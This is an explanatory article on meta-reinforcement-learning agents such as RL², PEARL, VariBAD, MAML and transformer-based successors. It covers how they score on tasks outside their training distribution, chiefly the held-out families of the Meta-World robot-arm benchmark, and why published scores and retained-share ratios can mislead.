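# How Meta-Reinforcement-Learning Agents Perform on Tasks Outside Their Training Distribution

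## What is a meta-reinforcement-learning agent, and when is a test task outside its training distribution?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An ordinary agent learns a single task and must start over on a new one, often practicing for millions of steps. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn another one within a few attempts. Researchers have tried it on simulated running robots, robot arms, mazes and video games.

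*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in which the agent learns a new task faster but needs a much longer training phase and loses some generality. The loss of generality is easy to overlook because the usual way of testing these agents cannot detect it. Understanding why requires a fairly exact idea of what the agent is and what its training optimises.

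### Tasks, trials and the training objective

A task is one environment with fixed dynamics and a fixed reward function. Formally, it is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ and an episode length. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

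In one example, a simulated two-legged robot has to run at a target speed v\* between 1 and 2 metres per second. At each step the agent earns the reward −|v − v\*|, where v is the robot's actual speed, so the reward is zero at the target speed and negative at any other. The agent does not observe v\* and has to infer it from the rewards. Each value of v\* defines a separate task, and only the reward function differs between tasks, while the robot's body and the floor stay the same.

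Meta-training needs a distribution over tasks, p(M), the training distribution. For the robot, it spreads target speeds evenly over 1 to 2 m/s. Training then repeats a loop: draw a task, let the agent run a trial in it, and adjust the network's weights so that later trials earn more. A trial is a run of consecutive episodes in the same task, and adaptation is any improvement within the trial that comes from experience of that task. If a trial has H episodes and the first K are free practice, training maximises

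J(θ) = E[ G(K+1) + G(K+2) + … + G(H) ]

θ is the agent's weights, and G(k) is the return of the k-th episode. The expectation E averages over tasks drawn from p(M) and over randomness within the episodes. A task with a target speed of 3 m/s contributes nothing to this sum, however well or badly the agent would perform on it.

### RL²: adaptation through memory

A memory-based agent feeds its history through a network with a memory, and training determines how the network uses that history. The standard example is *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), in which a network learns the learning algorithm itself. The network is recurrent, which means it carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

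At every step, the network receives the current state, the previous action, the reward for that action, and a flag that equals 1 if the episode has just ended. It then updates its hidden state and outputs probabilities for the next action. When an episode ends, the robot returns to the starting line but the hidden state carries over. The hidden state resets only when the trial ends and a new task replaces the old one. The weights stay fixed throughout, so whatever the agent learns about the task must be stored in the hidden state.

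Nobody programs the adaptation. It emerges because the objective covers the whole trial while the target changes between trials. A robot that always ran at 1.5 m/s would miss its target by 0.25 m/s on average, and a network that uses its reward history can do far better. Suppose the robot runs at 1.6 m/s and earns −0.2. The target must be 1.4 or 1.8. It speeds up to 1.7 and earns −0.1, which leaves only 1.8. Two informative steps settle the matter, and training favours any network whose hidden state tracks that sort of inference. (A transformer, which looks back over the stored history directly, can take the place of the recurrent network.)

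This works well on tasks from the training distribution. Duan and colleagues trained RL² on random slot-machine problems, in which the agent must find the best-paying of several arms. It collected an average of 6.7 units of reward with 5 arms and 10 pulls, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical method with optimality guarantees. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7.

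### PEARL and VariBAD: adaptation by inferring the task

An inference-based agent has an encoder, which uses experience to estimate a hidden task variable, and a policy, which chooses actions based on the current state and that estimate. The estimate is called the task belief, and it is usually a probability distribution, so it also represents the agent's uncertainty about the task. For the running robot, a good task variable would encode v\*. The networks learn this encoding during training without the designers specifying it.

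PEARL, from Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, works one episode at a time. Before the agent has any experience of the task, its belief over the task variable z is a standard normal distribution. The agent samples one value of z and holds it for a whole episode, running as if that guess were right. Afterwards the encoder takes each recorded transition (state, action, reward, next state) and outputs a Gaussian for it, and the product of these Gaussians becomes the new belief, or posterior:

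q(z | c₁, …, c_N) ∝ Ψ(z | c₁) × … × Ψ(z | c_N)

The agent then samples a new z from the posterior and runs again. The encoder multiplies Gaussian factors, one for each transition, so the order of the transitions doesn't affect the posterior. This is reasonable when a transition is evidence about the task regardless of when it occurred. The variance of a product of Gaussians depends only on the variances of the factors, so the posterior narrows with every added transition, even if the transitions are evidence for different tasks.

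During meta-training, the encoder learns from the errors of the critic, a second network that predicts future return. A penalty for deviating from the standard normal distribution tends to reduce how much the encoder stores beyond what the task requires. The overview *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes PEARL as a gradient-based method, though it also notes that PEARL's policy does not change within a task. Some readers reserve "gradient-based" for agents that change their weights on the new task.

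*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) updates its belief about the task after every step. Its encoder is a recurrent network like the one in RL², but it outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian over the task variable. The policy receives both along with the state, whereas PEARL's policy receives only a single sampled guess of the task variable. VariBAD's policy can therefore act differently depending on how uncertain the belief is.

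The other addition is a decoder. During meta-training, it uses the task variable to predict the states and rewards of the entire trial, including future ones. This trains the encoder to capture what distinguishes one task from another. At test time, the agent uses only the encoder and policy. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that without the decoder and its training loss, VariBAD reduces to RL².

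These agents differ in how many episodes they need on a new task before they perform well, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many episodes came before it. In simulated locomotion tests by Zintgraf and colleagues, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL started doing well in the third. Rakelly and colleagues accordingly scored PEARL after two episodes of data collection.

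Gradient-based learners such as MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) adapt by changing their weights. Meta-training searches for initial weights from which one or a few gradient steps on the new task's data produce a good policy. Beck and colleagues expect this design to handle unfamiliar tasks better but to need many more episodes in each.

### The Bayes-adaptive view

Both designs approximate a Bayes-optimal policy. To define this policy, suppose the agent keeps an exact belief b about which task it is in and updates it by Bayes' rule after every step. The physical state s and the belief b together form the state of a larger decision process, called the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its reward is the average reward under the current belief, and each step updates both s and b. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected return in this process, so it gives up immediate reward to gather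 information exactly when the expected gain in reward over the remaining time is larger than the loss.

Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate Bayes-optimal exploration with a 5×5 grid that hides a goal in one cell. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the candidate cells systematically. An agent that samples guesses, as PEARL does, picks one candidate, walks straight to it and then picks another, often revisiting cells it has already searched. The Bayes-optimal agent needs until the second episode to match an agent that can see the goal, while the sampling agent needs six episodes. Computing the Bayes-optimal policy exactly is infeasible for all but tiny problems. VariBAD approximates it with a learned belief, and RL² does so implicitly through its hidden state.

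The agent is optimal only relative to its initial belief, which in meta-RL comes from the training distribution. If the robot's target is 3 m/s and it runs at 1.6 m/s, it earns a reward of −1.4. No target in the training range of 1 to 2 m/s could produce that reward, because the error at 1.6 m/s would be at most 0.6. The reward narrows the target to either 0.2 or 3.0 m/s, but both have a prior probability of zero, so Bayes' rule can't produce a valid updated belief. The ideal agent's behavior is therefore undefined in this case. A trained network will still output an action, but its training didn't optimize that action for such a target. Zintgraf and colleagues expected such problems in both the inference and the policy.

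### Four kinds of test

"Unseen task" covers at least four situations, and papers do not always keep them apart.

**A fresh draw** is a new task sampled from the training distribution. For example, the robot trained on target speeds from 1 to 2 m/s is tested at 1.37 m/s, a speed it may not have seen in training but could have. This is the usual test. Rakelly and colleagues trained the half-cheetah, a simulated robot much like the one in this example, on 100 target speeds and tested it on 30 others from the same distribution.

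**Interpolation** tests parameter values inside the range covered in training. If training covered every speed from 1 to 2 m/s, an interpolation test is the same as a new draw from the training distribution. But if the robot trained only at 1.0–1.2 and 1.8–2.0 m/s, a target of 1.5 is inside the range yet has zero probability under the training distribution. Results reported as interpolation can therefore be for tasks outside the training distribution. Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, ran this kind of test on the half-cheetah, training at speeds of 0–0.5 and 3–3.5 and testing at five speeds from 0.75 to 2.75. The robot passes through those speeds whenever it accelerates towards 3, but in training it never has to hold one.

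**Extrapolation** tests values outside the training range. The robot might get a target speed of 0.5 or 2.5 m/s, or keep a target of 1.5 m/s but be heavier than it ever was in training. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tests extrapolation with physical parameters. In training, each parameter comes from an interval around its default value. In the extreme tests, each comes from one of two intervals on either side of the training interval. If the parameters are mass and friction, both are out of range in every extreme test, so a robot with an unusual mass never appears on a floor with ordinary friction. This design is stricter than changing one parameter at a time, and scores from the two designs are hard to compare. The distance from the training range also matters, because 2.1 m/s and 6 m/s both count as extrapolation.

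**A held-out family** is a kind of task absent from training. Tasks within a family, such as opening a door, differ only in positions or other parameters. Running at a target speed v\* is one family, and jumping a hurdle falls outside it because no value of v\* describes that task. Beck and colleagues call such differences between tasks non-parametric variety, and name benchmarks that contain it, such as Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The agent can at least be run on the new family if the states and actions have the same format as in training, as they usually do.

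Whether a test task counts as extrapolation or as part of a held-out family depends partly on how the task is described. If speed carries a sign, running backwards at 1 m/s is v\* = −1 and counts as extrapolation, but it also requires a gait the robot has never used. The distance between two tasks' parameters can therefore be a poor measure of how differently the robot has to move.

### Why a fresh draw cannot show the gap

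One agent for the running robot might learn a general rule of trying a speed, seeing how the reward changes, and adjusting the speed in the direction that improves it. Another might learn a table that converts early rewards into a speed between 1 and 2 m/s. Both reach the right speed on any target from the training distribution, and if they do so equally fast, their scores are identical. When the target is 3 m/s, the first agent keeps accelerating past 2 m/s, while the second stays at 2 m/s, which is 1 m/s too slow. Testing on more targets from the training distribution can't reveal this difference, because it appears only on targets outside that distribution.

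More training tasks make the test easier still. With 100 training speeds scattered at random between 1 and 2 m/s, a new speed from the same range is on average about half a centimetre per second from the nearest one. In some standard benchmarks, the training and test tasks differ even less. The half-cheetah direction task, which Zintgraf and colleagues used among others, has only two tasks, forwards and backwards, so the test tasks are the training tasks. Lee and Chung conclude that this style of evaluation reveals little about how vulnerable meta-RL is to a shift in the distribution, so they keep their training and test tasks strictly disjoint.

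Testing an agent on new tasks drawn from the training distribution is still useful. It shows whether the agent has learned to adapt at all, and without it, a poor score on tasks outside the distribution is hard to interpret.

### The retained share

Once there are two scores, one on training tasks and one on test tasks, the natural summary is their ratio. The retained share is the score on test tasks divided by the score on training tasks. An agent that solves 80% of its training tasks and 40% of the test tasks has a retained share of 0.5. The ratio can flatter a weak agent, as these invented numbers show:

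| Invented agent | Success on training tasks | Success on test tasks | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% | 0.50 |
| B | 20% | 16% | 0.80 |
| C | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |

Agent B retains most of its training performance, but that performance was very low, and it fails 84% of the test tasks. A and C perform equally well on the test tasks, but A learned its training tasks well and lost half of that performance on the new ones, while C never learned its training tasks properly. Both the test score and the retained share are needed, because the test score alone doesn't show this difference between A and C, and the retained share alone would rank B above A.

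The ratio also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. The running robot's rewards are negative. If it averages −0.05 per step on training speeds and −0.20 on test speeds, dividing gives a retained share of 4, as if performance had quadrupled. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, but the share becomes 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. Success rates avoid this problem. Returns can be rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a strong reference method scores 1, as Duan and colleagues did in plotting their slot-machine results.

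The ratio also depends on which score is used. In an early extrapolation test, Duan and colleagues trained RL² to find a target in 5×5 mazes, with two episodes per maze, and then tested it in 9×9 mazes with four times as many steps per episode. The published figures come from the best of several training runs. First-episode success fell from 99.3% to 97.1%, a retained share of 0.98. They also measured how often the second episode took no longer than the first, a rough sign that the agent had remembered where the target was. That figure fell from 91.7% to 71.4%, a retained share of 0.78, which suggests that the agent was noticeably worse at using what it had found in the first episode.

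Finally, some test tasks are harder than the training tasks. If the robot's legs cannot reach 6 m/s, every agent will score badly at that speed, including one trained at it. Lee and Chung handle this by training an oracle, a reference agent that practises on the training and test tasks together. The gap between an ordinary agent's score and the oracle's is a better measure of how much the missing experience lowers performance. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the oracle has already learned where to look, while an agent new to the test tasks must use some of its steps to find out.

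## How do these agents score on manipulation tasks they never trained on?

The robot-arm benchmark Meta-World includes two tests on held-out task families. On the smaller test, the best agents in papers from 2019, 2021 and 2024 succeeded in 36%, 36% and about 35% of their attempts. Over the same period, the best success rate on the training families rose from 50% to over 80%, so better learning of those families has so far done little to raise the best held-out score on this test.

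### Fifty task families for one arm

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built the Meta-World benchmark because they considered the usual tests, such as a running robot with a new target speed, too narrow. They argued that an agent that has practised only one kind of task has little hope of quickly learning to open a door if it has never encountered one. The benchmark has 50 task families for a simulated Sawyer robot arm at a table, including pressing buttons, closing drawers, turning faucets, fitting a nut onto a peg and dropping a basketball through a hoop.

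Within each family, the positions of the object and the goal change from task to task. Otherwise, a network could memorise that an object in one place is a door and an object in another is a drawer. The variation also makes families overlap. For example, closing a drawer and pushing a block take almost the same movement from some starting positions. Yu and colleagues hoped this overlap would help an agent carry skills from one family to another.

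A single network has to control the arm in every family, so all 50 share one format for observations and actions. In the 2019 version, an observation was nine numbers giving the three-dimensional positions of the gripper, the object, and either the goal or a second object. The 2021 version uses 39 numbers, adding the objects' orientations, how far the gripper is open, and the readings from the previous time step. Neither version gives the object's name or shape, so the agent has to work out whether it is handling, say, a drawer or a door from the way the object moves and the rewards the agent earns. An action moves the gripper and opens or closes its fingers.

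The rewards also follow a common pattern. A placing task rewards the agent for bringing the gripper to the object, then lifting the object, then bringing it to the target. A pushing task leaves out the lifting. These rewards help the agent learn, but they don't reliably show whether it completed the task, so the benchmark measures success separately. In most families, an attempt succeeds if the object comes within a set distance of its target, which in the 2021 version is 2 cm for a door lock and 8 cm for a door. A few families have their own criterion, such as driving a nail more than 9 cm into a block. An agent's score is its mean success rate across families.

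Yu and colleagues also checked that the arm can do every task by training a separate ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on each family. These agents learned all 50 families at least to some degree, so a zero on a held-out family doesn't mean the task is impossible. But they practised for much longer than a meta-RL agent does, and the task may still be very hard to learn in the few episodes a meta-RL agent gets (ten per task in the 2019 tests).

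### ML1, ML10 and ML45

The benchmark has three tests for meta-RL agents. ML1 uses a single task family, with 50 combinations of object and goal positions for training and 10 others for testing. The observation leaves out the goal, so the agent has to find it by trial and error. The test combinations come from the same distribution as the training ones, so ML1 measures only whether the agent can adapt within a family it trained on.

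In ML10, the agent trains on 10 task families and is tested on 5 others, while in ML45 it trains on 45 and is tested on the remaining 5. In both, the observations don't include the task family, so the agent has to identify the task from experience. *Meta-World+* (2025), a later revision of the benchmark, keeps the five held-out families and still uses mean success rate as the metric.

The held-out tests are fairly lenient because the designers chose training families to resemble the test families. The Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, the maintainers' documentation, still describes the selection this way. In ML10, for example, the agent learns to close a drawer and open a door, then is tested on opening a drawer and closing a door, so the objects are familiar and only the required movements are new.

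Each of the five test families counts for 20 percentage points of the average, so an agent that always solves one and never solves the other four scores 20%. ML10 and ML45 also hold out different families. ML10's test families include closing a door and placing a puck on a shelf, while ML45's include unlocking a door and moving a puck from one bin to another. If an agent scores higher on ML45 than on ML10, the extra training families may have helped, or the ML45 test families may be easier for it.

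### The first results, in 2019

Yu and colleagues tested RL² and PEARL, with MAML as the gradient-based comparison. These are their 2019 success rates, with the retained shares that follow from them:

| Agent | ML10 training | ML10 held-out | Retained share | ML45 training | ML45 held-out | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 50% | 10% | 0.20 | 43.2% | 20% | 0.46 |
| PEARL | 42.8% | 0% | 0 | 11.4% | 30% | 2.64 |
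| MAML | 25% | 36% | 1.44 | 21.1% | 23.9% | 1.13 |

RL² learned the training families best on both ML10 and ML45, but it solved only a tenth of its held-out attempts on ML10. PEARL solved none of its held-out attempts there. On ML45, PEARL had the best held-out score but the worst training score of the three agents. Yu and colleagues suggested that the additional training families helped it find structure shared across tasks. But the test families also differ between ML10 and ML45, which explains the improvement equally well, and an agent that solves barely a ninth of its training attempts can't have learned much shared structure.

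Scores on the training tasks were low too. Yu and colleagues also trained ordinary agents on many families at once, told them which family they were in, and kept the positions of objects and goals fixed. The best of these agents reached 88% on 10 families but only 36% on all 50, so learning 50 families with one agent was hard even without hidden goals or unfamiliar tasks.

That left open the possibility that agents failed on held-out families mainly because they had never mastered the training families. If so, fixing the training should also raise the held-out scores.

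### The 2021 results

The revised paper of 2021 offered a first check. Yu and colleagues had rewritten the reward functions, so that most families now pay at most 10 per step, and they tested the three agents again. (The paper's running text swaps some of the ML10 test scores, so the figures below come from its results table.)

| Agent | ML10 training | ML10 held-out | Retained share | ML45 training | ML45 held-out | Retained share |
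|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 0.41 | 70% | 33.3% | 0.48 |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13% | 0.56 | 14.5% | 22% | 1.52 |
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 0.71 | 40.7% | 39.9% | 0.98 |

RL² gives the optimistic reading some support, since its held-out success on ML10 rose by 26 points. But its training success rose by 37, so the gap between the two grew from 40 points to 51. RL² nearly mastered the ten training families but did far worse on the five new families, even though the designers had picked the training families to resemble the new ones.

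PEARL's retained share of 1.52 on ML45 is probably the least impressive result in the table, although it looks like the best. PEARL succeeded on only 22% of its held-out attempts and less than 15% of its training attempts. A ratio above one doesn't show that PEARL adapted better to the new tasks than to the old ones, because the two sets of families differ in difficulty and the five held-out families may be easier than the average training family. A single easy family could account for the result. If PEARL solved one held-out family every time, another 10% of the time, and the other three never, its average would be the published 22%.

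MAML's share of 0.98 needs the same caution, though its scores are respectable. It had the highest held-out success on ML45, but its 6.6-point lead over RL² equals only a third of one test family. On ML10, RL² had the higher held-out success by 4.2 points. These results therefore only weakly support Beck and colleagues' expectation that gradient-based learners cope better with unfamiliar tasks. MAML kept a larger share of its training performance on both tests, mostly because that performance was lower to begin with.

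### Transformers and better training

The RL² of these tests used a recurrent network. Melo (2022), in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, replaced it with a transformer in an agent called TrMRL. TrMRL encodes each recent step (state, action, reward and a flag for the end of an episode) as a vector. At step t, a transformer layer forms a weighted average of the encoded steps:

μ(t) = α(t,1)·v(1) + α(t,2)·v(2) + … + α(t,t)·v(t)

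Here v(n) is the encoding of step n. The weight α(t,n) is larger when step n is more similar to the current step, by a measure the network learns in training. After several such layers, the policy uses the result to choose an action. The network's parameters stay fixed on a new task, but the α values change with the agent's recent experience. Melo argues that this lets TrMRL adapt quickly.

TrMRL outperformed RL², PEARL, VariBAD and MAML on ML45, but Melo scored the agents only on the 45 training families, not the five held-out ones. The result shows that a transformer can learn many families at once. VariBAD finished below RL². Melo suspects that VariBAD's extra training objective, predicting states and rewards, gives the recurrent network conflicting signals when the families differ this much.

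*AMAGO-2* (Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues, 2024) addresses the training problem directly. Its agent, also a transformer with memory, has a critic that predicts future return. A standard critic learns by minimising the squared error of its predictions, which gives more weight to families with large returns. If the return is 1,000 in one family and 10 in another, and the critic is off by 10% in both, the errors are 100 and 1. Their squares are 10,000 and 1, so training concentrates almost entirely on the first family. Meta-World's designers gave the families similar maximum rewards, but the agent masters some families sooner than others, so their returns still diverge during training.

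AMAGO-2 divides the range of possible returns into 128 bins, with narrower bins for small returns, and trains the critic to pick the right bin. A 10% error then receives about the same penalty in every task family. The policy learns by imitating its past actions that the critic rates above the policy's current average, no matter how far above. Neither change requires information about which family the agent is in.

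After 100 million steps, this agent had more than twice the success rate of the original RL² with the same amount of training, and after 400 million steps it was still 1.4 times as successful. Grigsby and colleagues also compared it with a version of MuZero, an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Ankesh Anand and colleagues had trained that version on Meta-World for *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2022). AMAGO-2 matched its score at 50 million steps. All these figures are again for the 45 training families, so they are evidence about learning many families but don't show how either agent would do on a new one.

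Grigsby and colleagues concentrated on the training families because they thought that learning to adapt to new families from just 45 examples "is not realistic without additional assumptions". An agent can often recognise a training family from the objects on the table in its first observation, so training puts little pressure on it to learn how to approach an unfamiliar one. They expect that pressure to appear only with far more families, and argue that agents struggle to learn many tasks at once long before the number of families is that large. Yu and colleagues were more hopeful in 2019 and took the nonzero held-out scores as a sign that both tests were solvable.

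### A transformer tested on held-out families

Shala, Biedenkapp and Grabocka (2024), in *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, did test on the held-out families. They thought TrMRL's memory was too short because it covers only the five most recent steps. Their agent, HTrMRL, uses a run of five consecutive steps from each of 25 episodes. A first transformer condenses each run into one vector. A second compares the 25 vectors and produces a description of the task, which the policy receives along with the current state.

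HTrMRL's two-stage design reduces computation. A single transformer would compare each of the 125 steps with all 125 steps, making 15,625 comparisons per layer. HTrMRL makes 25 comparisons within each of the 25 runs and 625 between runs, for a total of 1,250.

Shala and colleagues trained HTrMRL and five other agents (RL², PEARL, VariBAD, TrMRL and MAML) for 50 million steps each, with five training runs per agent. On the pushing family in ML1, HTrMRL and TrMRL reached a success rate of 1.0 in training and more than 0.8 on new positions. Both agents thus adapted well within a task family they had trained on.

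HTrMRL did much worse on new task families than on those it trained on. It was the only agent to exceed a success rate of 0.8 on the training families of ML10 and 0.6 on those of ML45, but its success rate on held-out families was about 0.35 on ML10 and 0.4 on ML45. It therefore kept at most about 44% of its training success rate on ML10 and 67% on ML45. HTrMRL still beat the other agents in this comparison, including TrMRL, which suggests that comparing experience across episodes helps with new families too.

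HTrMRL's scores are nevertheless close to the best of 2021, when RL² had 35.8% on ML10 and MAML had 39.9% on ML45. HTrMRL may have needed less training, since Grigsby and colleagues cite RL² results from runs of up to 400 million steps. But this is discouraging for the optimistic reading of 2019, because agents can now learn ML10's training families well, yet the best still fail nearly two thirds of their attempts at the held-out families.

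### Which held-out families do the agents solve?

An average of 0.35 could come from an agent that succeeds about a third of the time in every family, or from one that solves some families and fails completely in others. Shala and colleagues report enough results for single families to show that the second description is closer. The table adds the distance from the target that counts as success in the 2021 version of the benchmark:

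| Held-out family | Test | Distance allowed | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | ML10 | 8 cm | up to 0.6 |
| Place a puck on a shelf | ML10 | 7 cm | no agent above 0.12 |
| Unlock a door | ML45 | 2 cm | TrMRL 0.6, RL² 0.4, HTrMRL 0.3 |
| Move a puck from one bin to another | ML45 | 5 cm | HTrMRL 0.3, VariBAD 0.05, RL², PEARL, TrMRL and MAML 0 |

RL², PEARL, TrMRL and MAML did not complete a single episode of the bin task. On the shelf task, even the best agent failed about seven times in eight. HTrMRL's average success rate of 0.35 across ML10's five test tasks must therefore come almost entirely from the four besides the shelf task. The five rates add up to 1.75, and the shelf task contributes at most 0.12, so the other four average about 0.41 or more. Shala and colleagues show HTrMRL closing the door and sweeping a block into a hole, two tasks it never trained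 on.

The agents' ranking also changes from one task family to another. HTrMRL has the higher average on ML45, but TrMRL unlocks the door twice as often. A difference of 30 percentage points in one family moves the five-family average by 6 points, about the gap between MAML and RL² on ML45 in 2021.

Which families are hard seems to depend more on the kind of movement required than on the distance allowed. Unlocking the door has the strictest limit of the four and still has some of the highest success rates. A push in the right direction can close a door or turn a lock, and pushing is common in the training families. The shelf and bin tasks require the arm to grasp a puck, lift it and put it down in a particular place, and an error at any stage ruins the attempt. We would expect roughly this pattern if transfer depends on the overlap between families that Yu and colleagues had hoped for, since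 closing a drawer and closing a door are similar movements, but four families are too few to establish this.

Most of the agents may also never have properly learned to grasp. HTrMRL, which did best on the training families, was the only agent with more than a trace of success on the bin task. The others may have failed it as much because they hadn't learned to grasp in training as because they couldn't adapt.

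## Why do published scores on the same held-out manipulation tasks disagree?

In October, *METTA* (Najar, Hasani et al., 2026) reported that its agent succeeds in over 50% of its attempts at the held-out families of ML10 and ML45. A month later, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal et al., 2026) reported that its agent, MetaBFM, fails on all five held-out families of ML45. METTA's score is well above the 35–40% of the best earlier agents, while MetaBFM's is below RL²'s 2019 score.

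Both reports can be correct. The agents are different, and the two groups also ran noticeably different tests under the same name:

| Setting on ML45 | METTA | MetaBFM |
|---|---|---|
| Goal position | visible | hidden |
| Simulated arm | Sawyer | Franka Panda |
| Steps per episode | 500 | 250 |
| Episodes per trial in training | 5 | 2 |
| Training runs | 5 | 1 |

Neither group ran its agent in the other's setup, so we can't tell how much each of these differences contributed to the 50-point gap. Other experiments have measured the effects of some of these choices, and of several others that aren't in the table.

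### Two sets of rewards

Meta-World has had two sets of reward functions, V1 from the 2019 paper and V2 from the 2021 revision. V2 replaced V1 in the software without clear documentation, and researchers continued to compare scores across the two versions. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues restored both and measured the difference between them.

The V1 functions are all variants of one pick-and-place reward. In the pick-and-place task itself, this reward starts slightly below zero and rises to about 1,200 per step. For V2, the designers wrote a mostly separate function for each family. Each function combines several soft conditions, such as whether the gripper is holding the object, and gives a reward of 10 per step once the arm has solved the task.

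Scores can differ greatly between versions, so comparing across them can be misleading. PaCo, an agent that learns ten families at once and is given the identity of the current one, succeeded in 26.2% of attempts with V1 and 73.6% with V2, though these scores are for training families.

For meta-RL, McLean and colleagues trained MAML and RL² on both V1 and V2, running each combination ten times with different random seeds. Each agent had ten episodes to adapt to a held-out task, then three scored episodes for each goal position. There was no statistical difference between MAML on V1, MAML on V2 and RL² on V2. RL² on V1 scored much lower, about as low as it had in 2019.

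McLean and colleagues think V1 makes RL² difficult to train because RL² receives the previous reward as an input at every step. V1's raw rewards, which are in the hundreds, enter the network next to positions measured in fractions of a metre. MAML uses rewards only to calculate its weight updates. Before each update, its implementation subtracts a prediction of the return, which it refits directly to the latest data. They think this keeps the updates at a manageable size with either version of the rewards.

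This result weakens the case that agents do better on new task families when they learn the training families better. The V1 rewards had handicapped RL² in particular, so the change of rewards could account for most of its 26-point rise in held-out success on ML10 between 2019 and 2021, which had seemed to support that claim.

McLean and colleagues also built an intermediate test, ML25, with 25 training families. They chose 12 families that an agent trained on all 50 had solved and 13 that it had not. MAML scored about the same on ML10, ML25 and ML45. These scores give no sign that the extra training families helped, but they don't rule it out, because the held-out families differ between ML10 and ML45.

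### How METTA adapts

RL² stores what it has learned about a task in a vector. METTA's memory within an episode is a small neural network that the agent trains as it acts.

At each step t, METTA encodes the same inputs as RL² and derives three vectors from them, called the key k, the value v and the query q. The memory network f, with weights M, then takes one gradient step towards predicting the value from the key:

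M(t) = M(t−1) − η(t) · ∇ ½‖f(k(t)) − v(t)‖²

Here η(t) is a learned step size, and the gradient with respect to M is evaluated at M's previous value. The agent then feeds the query q(t) to the updated network, and the output f(q(t)) represents what the agent has gathered so far in the episode. Meta-training determines how the agent forms k, v and q, so that learning to predict v stores information the policy can use.

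M resets to its learned initial value at the start of each episode. To carry information between episodes, METTA saves each episode's last output as a summary. An attention layer averages these summaries, weighting those most relevant to the current step more heavily, and adds the average to the current output. The policy receives the result along with the current state. All the other weights stay fixed on a new task, so METTA counts as a memory-based agent even though it updates its memory by gradient descent.

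Najar and colleagues compared METTA with RL², PEARL, VariBAD, MAML, TrMRL and two other transformers, AMAGO (the predecessor of AMAGO-2) and ECET (a later agent from the group behind HTrMRL). Every agent used its own software's default settings, the same number of training steps and five seeds, and had 25 episodes in each test trial. METTA led by up to about 40 percentage points on the held-out families. Najar and colleagues plot the scores as curves, and the only overall held-out figure they state in the text is "over 50%". Giving every agent the same number of training steps favours those that learn quickly, so part of METTA's lead may reflect faster learning.

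### What ML10 measures when the goal is visible

All the agents in that comparison could see the goal's coordinates on ML10 and ML45. Najar and colleagues call this the standard convention and hide the goal only on ML1. But according to *Meta-World+*, meta-RL agents should see zeros in place of the goal, and the MetaBFM experiments follow that rule.

The original descriptions allowed both readings. Yu and colleagues say explicitly that ML1 hides the goal, and their observation format fills the goal's three numbers with zeros whenever the agent isn't meant to see it. In its documentation for ML10, the Farama Foundation says only that the agent doesn't receive the identity of the task.

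Najar and colleagues also let the positions of the object and goal change between episodes of a trial, so only the family stays the same and a trial doesn't repeat a single task in the usual sense. The agent can see where the goal is now, and remembering where the goal was in the last episode wouldn't help.

One of their own experiments shows how much this matters. They switched off METTA's memory updates but kept the summaries of earlier episodes. On ML10, performance hardly changed. It did change on two tests in which the agent has to find the goal:

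- In PointMaze, a 7×7 maze that pays a reward only at the goal, success on test tasks fell sharply.
- On the pushing family of ML1, with the goal hidden, success in the first episode was much lower. It improved over the trial but was still below the full agent's after 25 episodes.

Najar and colleagues explain that when the goal is visible, the agent mainly has to identify the task family, which is easy once it has learned to. The equations suggest a stronger conclusion. If M never changes, f(q(t)) depends only on the current step's inputs, so the agent's only memory is the previous action and reward, the previous readings that Meta-World includes in each observation, and one summary for each past episode. An agent with so little memory performs about as well on ML10 as the full METTA.

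A high score on ML10 with visible goals is therefore mostly evidence that the agent's skills transfer. It has learned to move objects to positions it can see, and it can apply some of those movements to a drawer or lever it has never handled. That ability is useful, but the score is weak evidence that the agent can work out by trial and error what an unfamiliar task requires.

Experience from earlier episodes still matters, since METTA's held-out success on ML10 stayed at about 0.3 without the summaries. The summaries may help METTA select the familiar movement that suits the new object. Najar and colleagues found that METTA's internal representations of test tasks lie close to those of related training tasks, which fits this explanation.

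The experiment also casts doubt on their suggestion that METTA beats RL² because its memory learns during the episode, while RL²'s is more passive. That may be true in PointMaze, but on ML10 METTA does nearly as well with that learning switched off. When they replaced its memory with a GRU, a standard recurrent network, the agent still learned the training families but did much worse on the held-out ones. Perhaps a recurrent memory makes it easier to memorise sequences typical of the training families. Giving the policy the current state directly, instead of only through the memory, also improved held-out scores on ML10, which again suggests much of the score depends on reacting well to the current observation.

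Hidden goals can't fully explain MetaBFM's failure, because MAML and RL² solved some held-out tasks without seeing the goal in experiments by McLean and colleagues. MetaBFM had a different arm and simulator, shorter episodes and only two episodes per training trial. Grigsby and colleagues could do only one training run on Meta-World, so we don't know how much the score would vary between runs.

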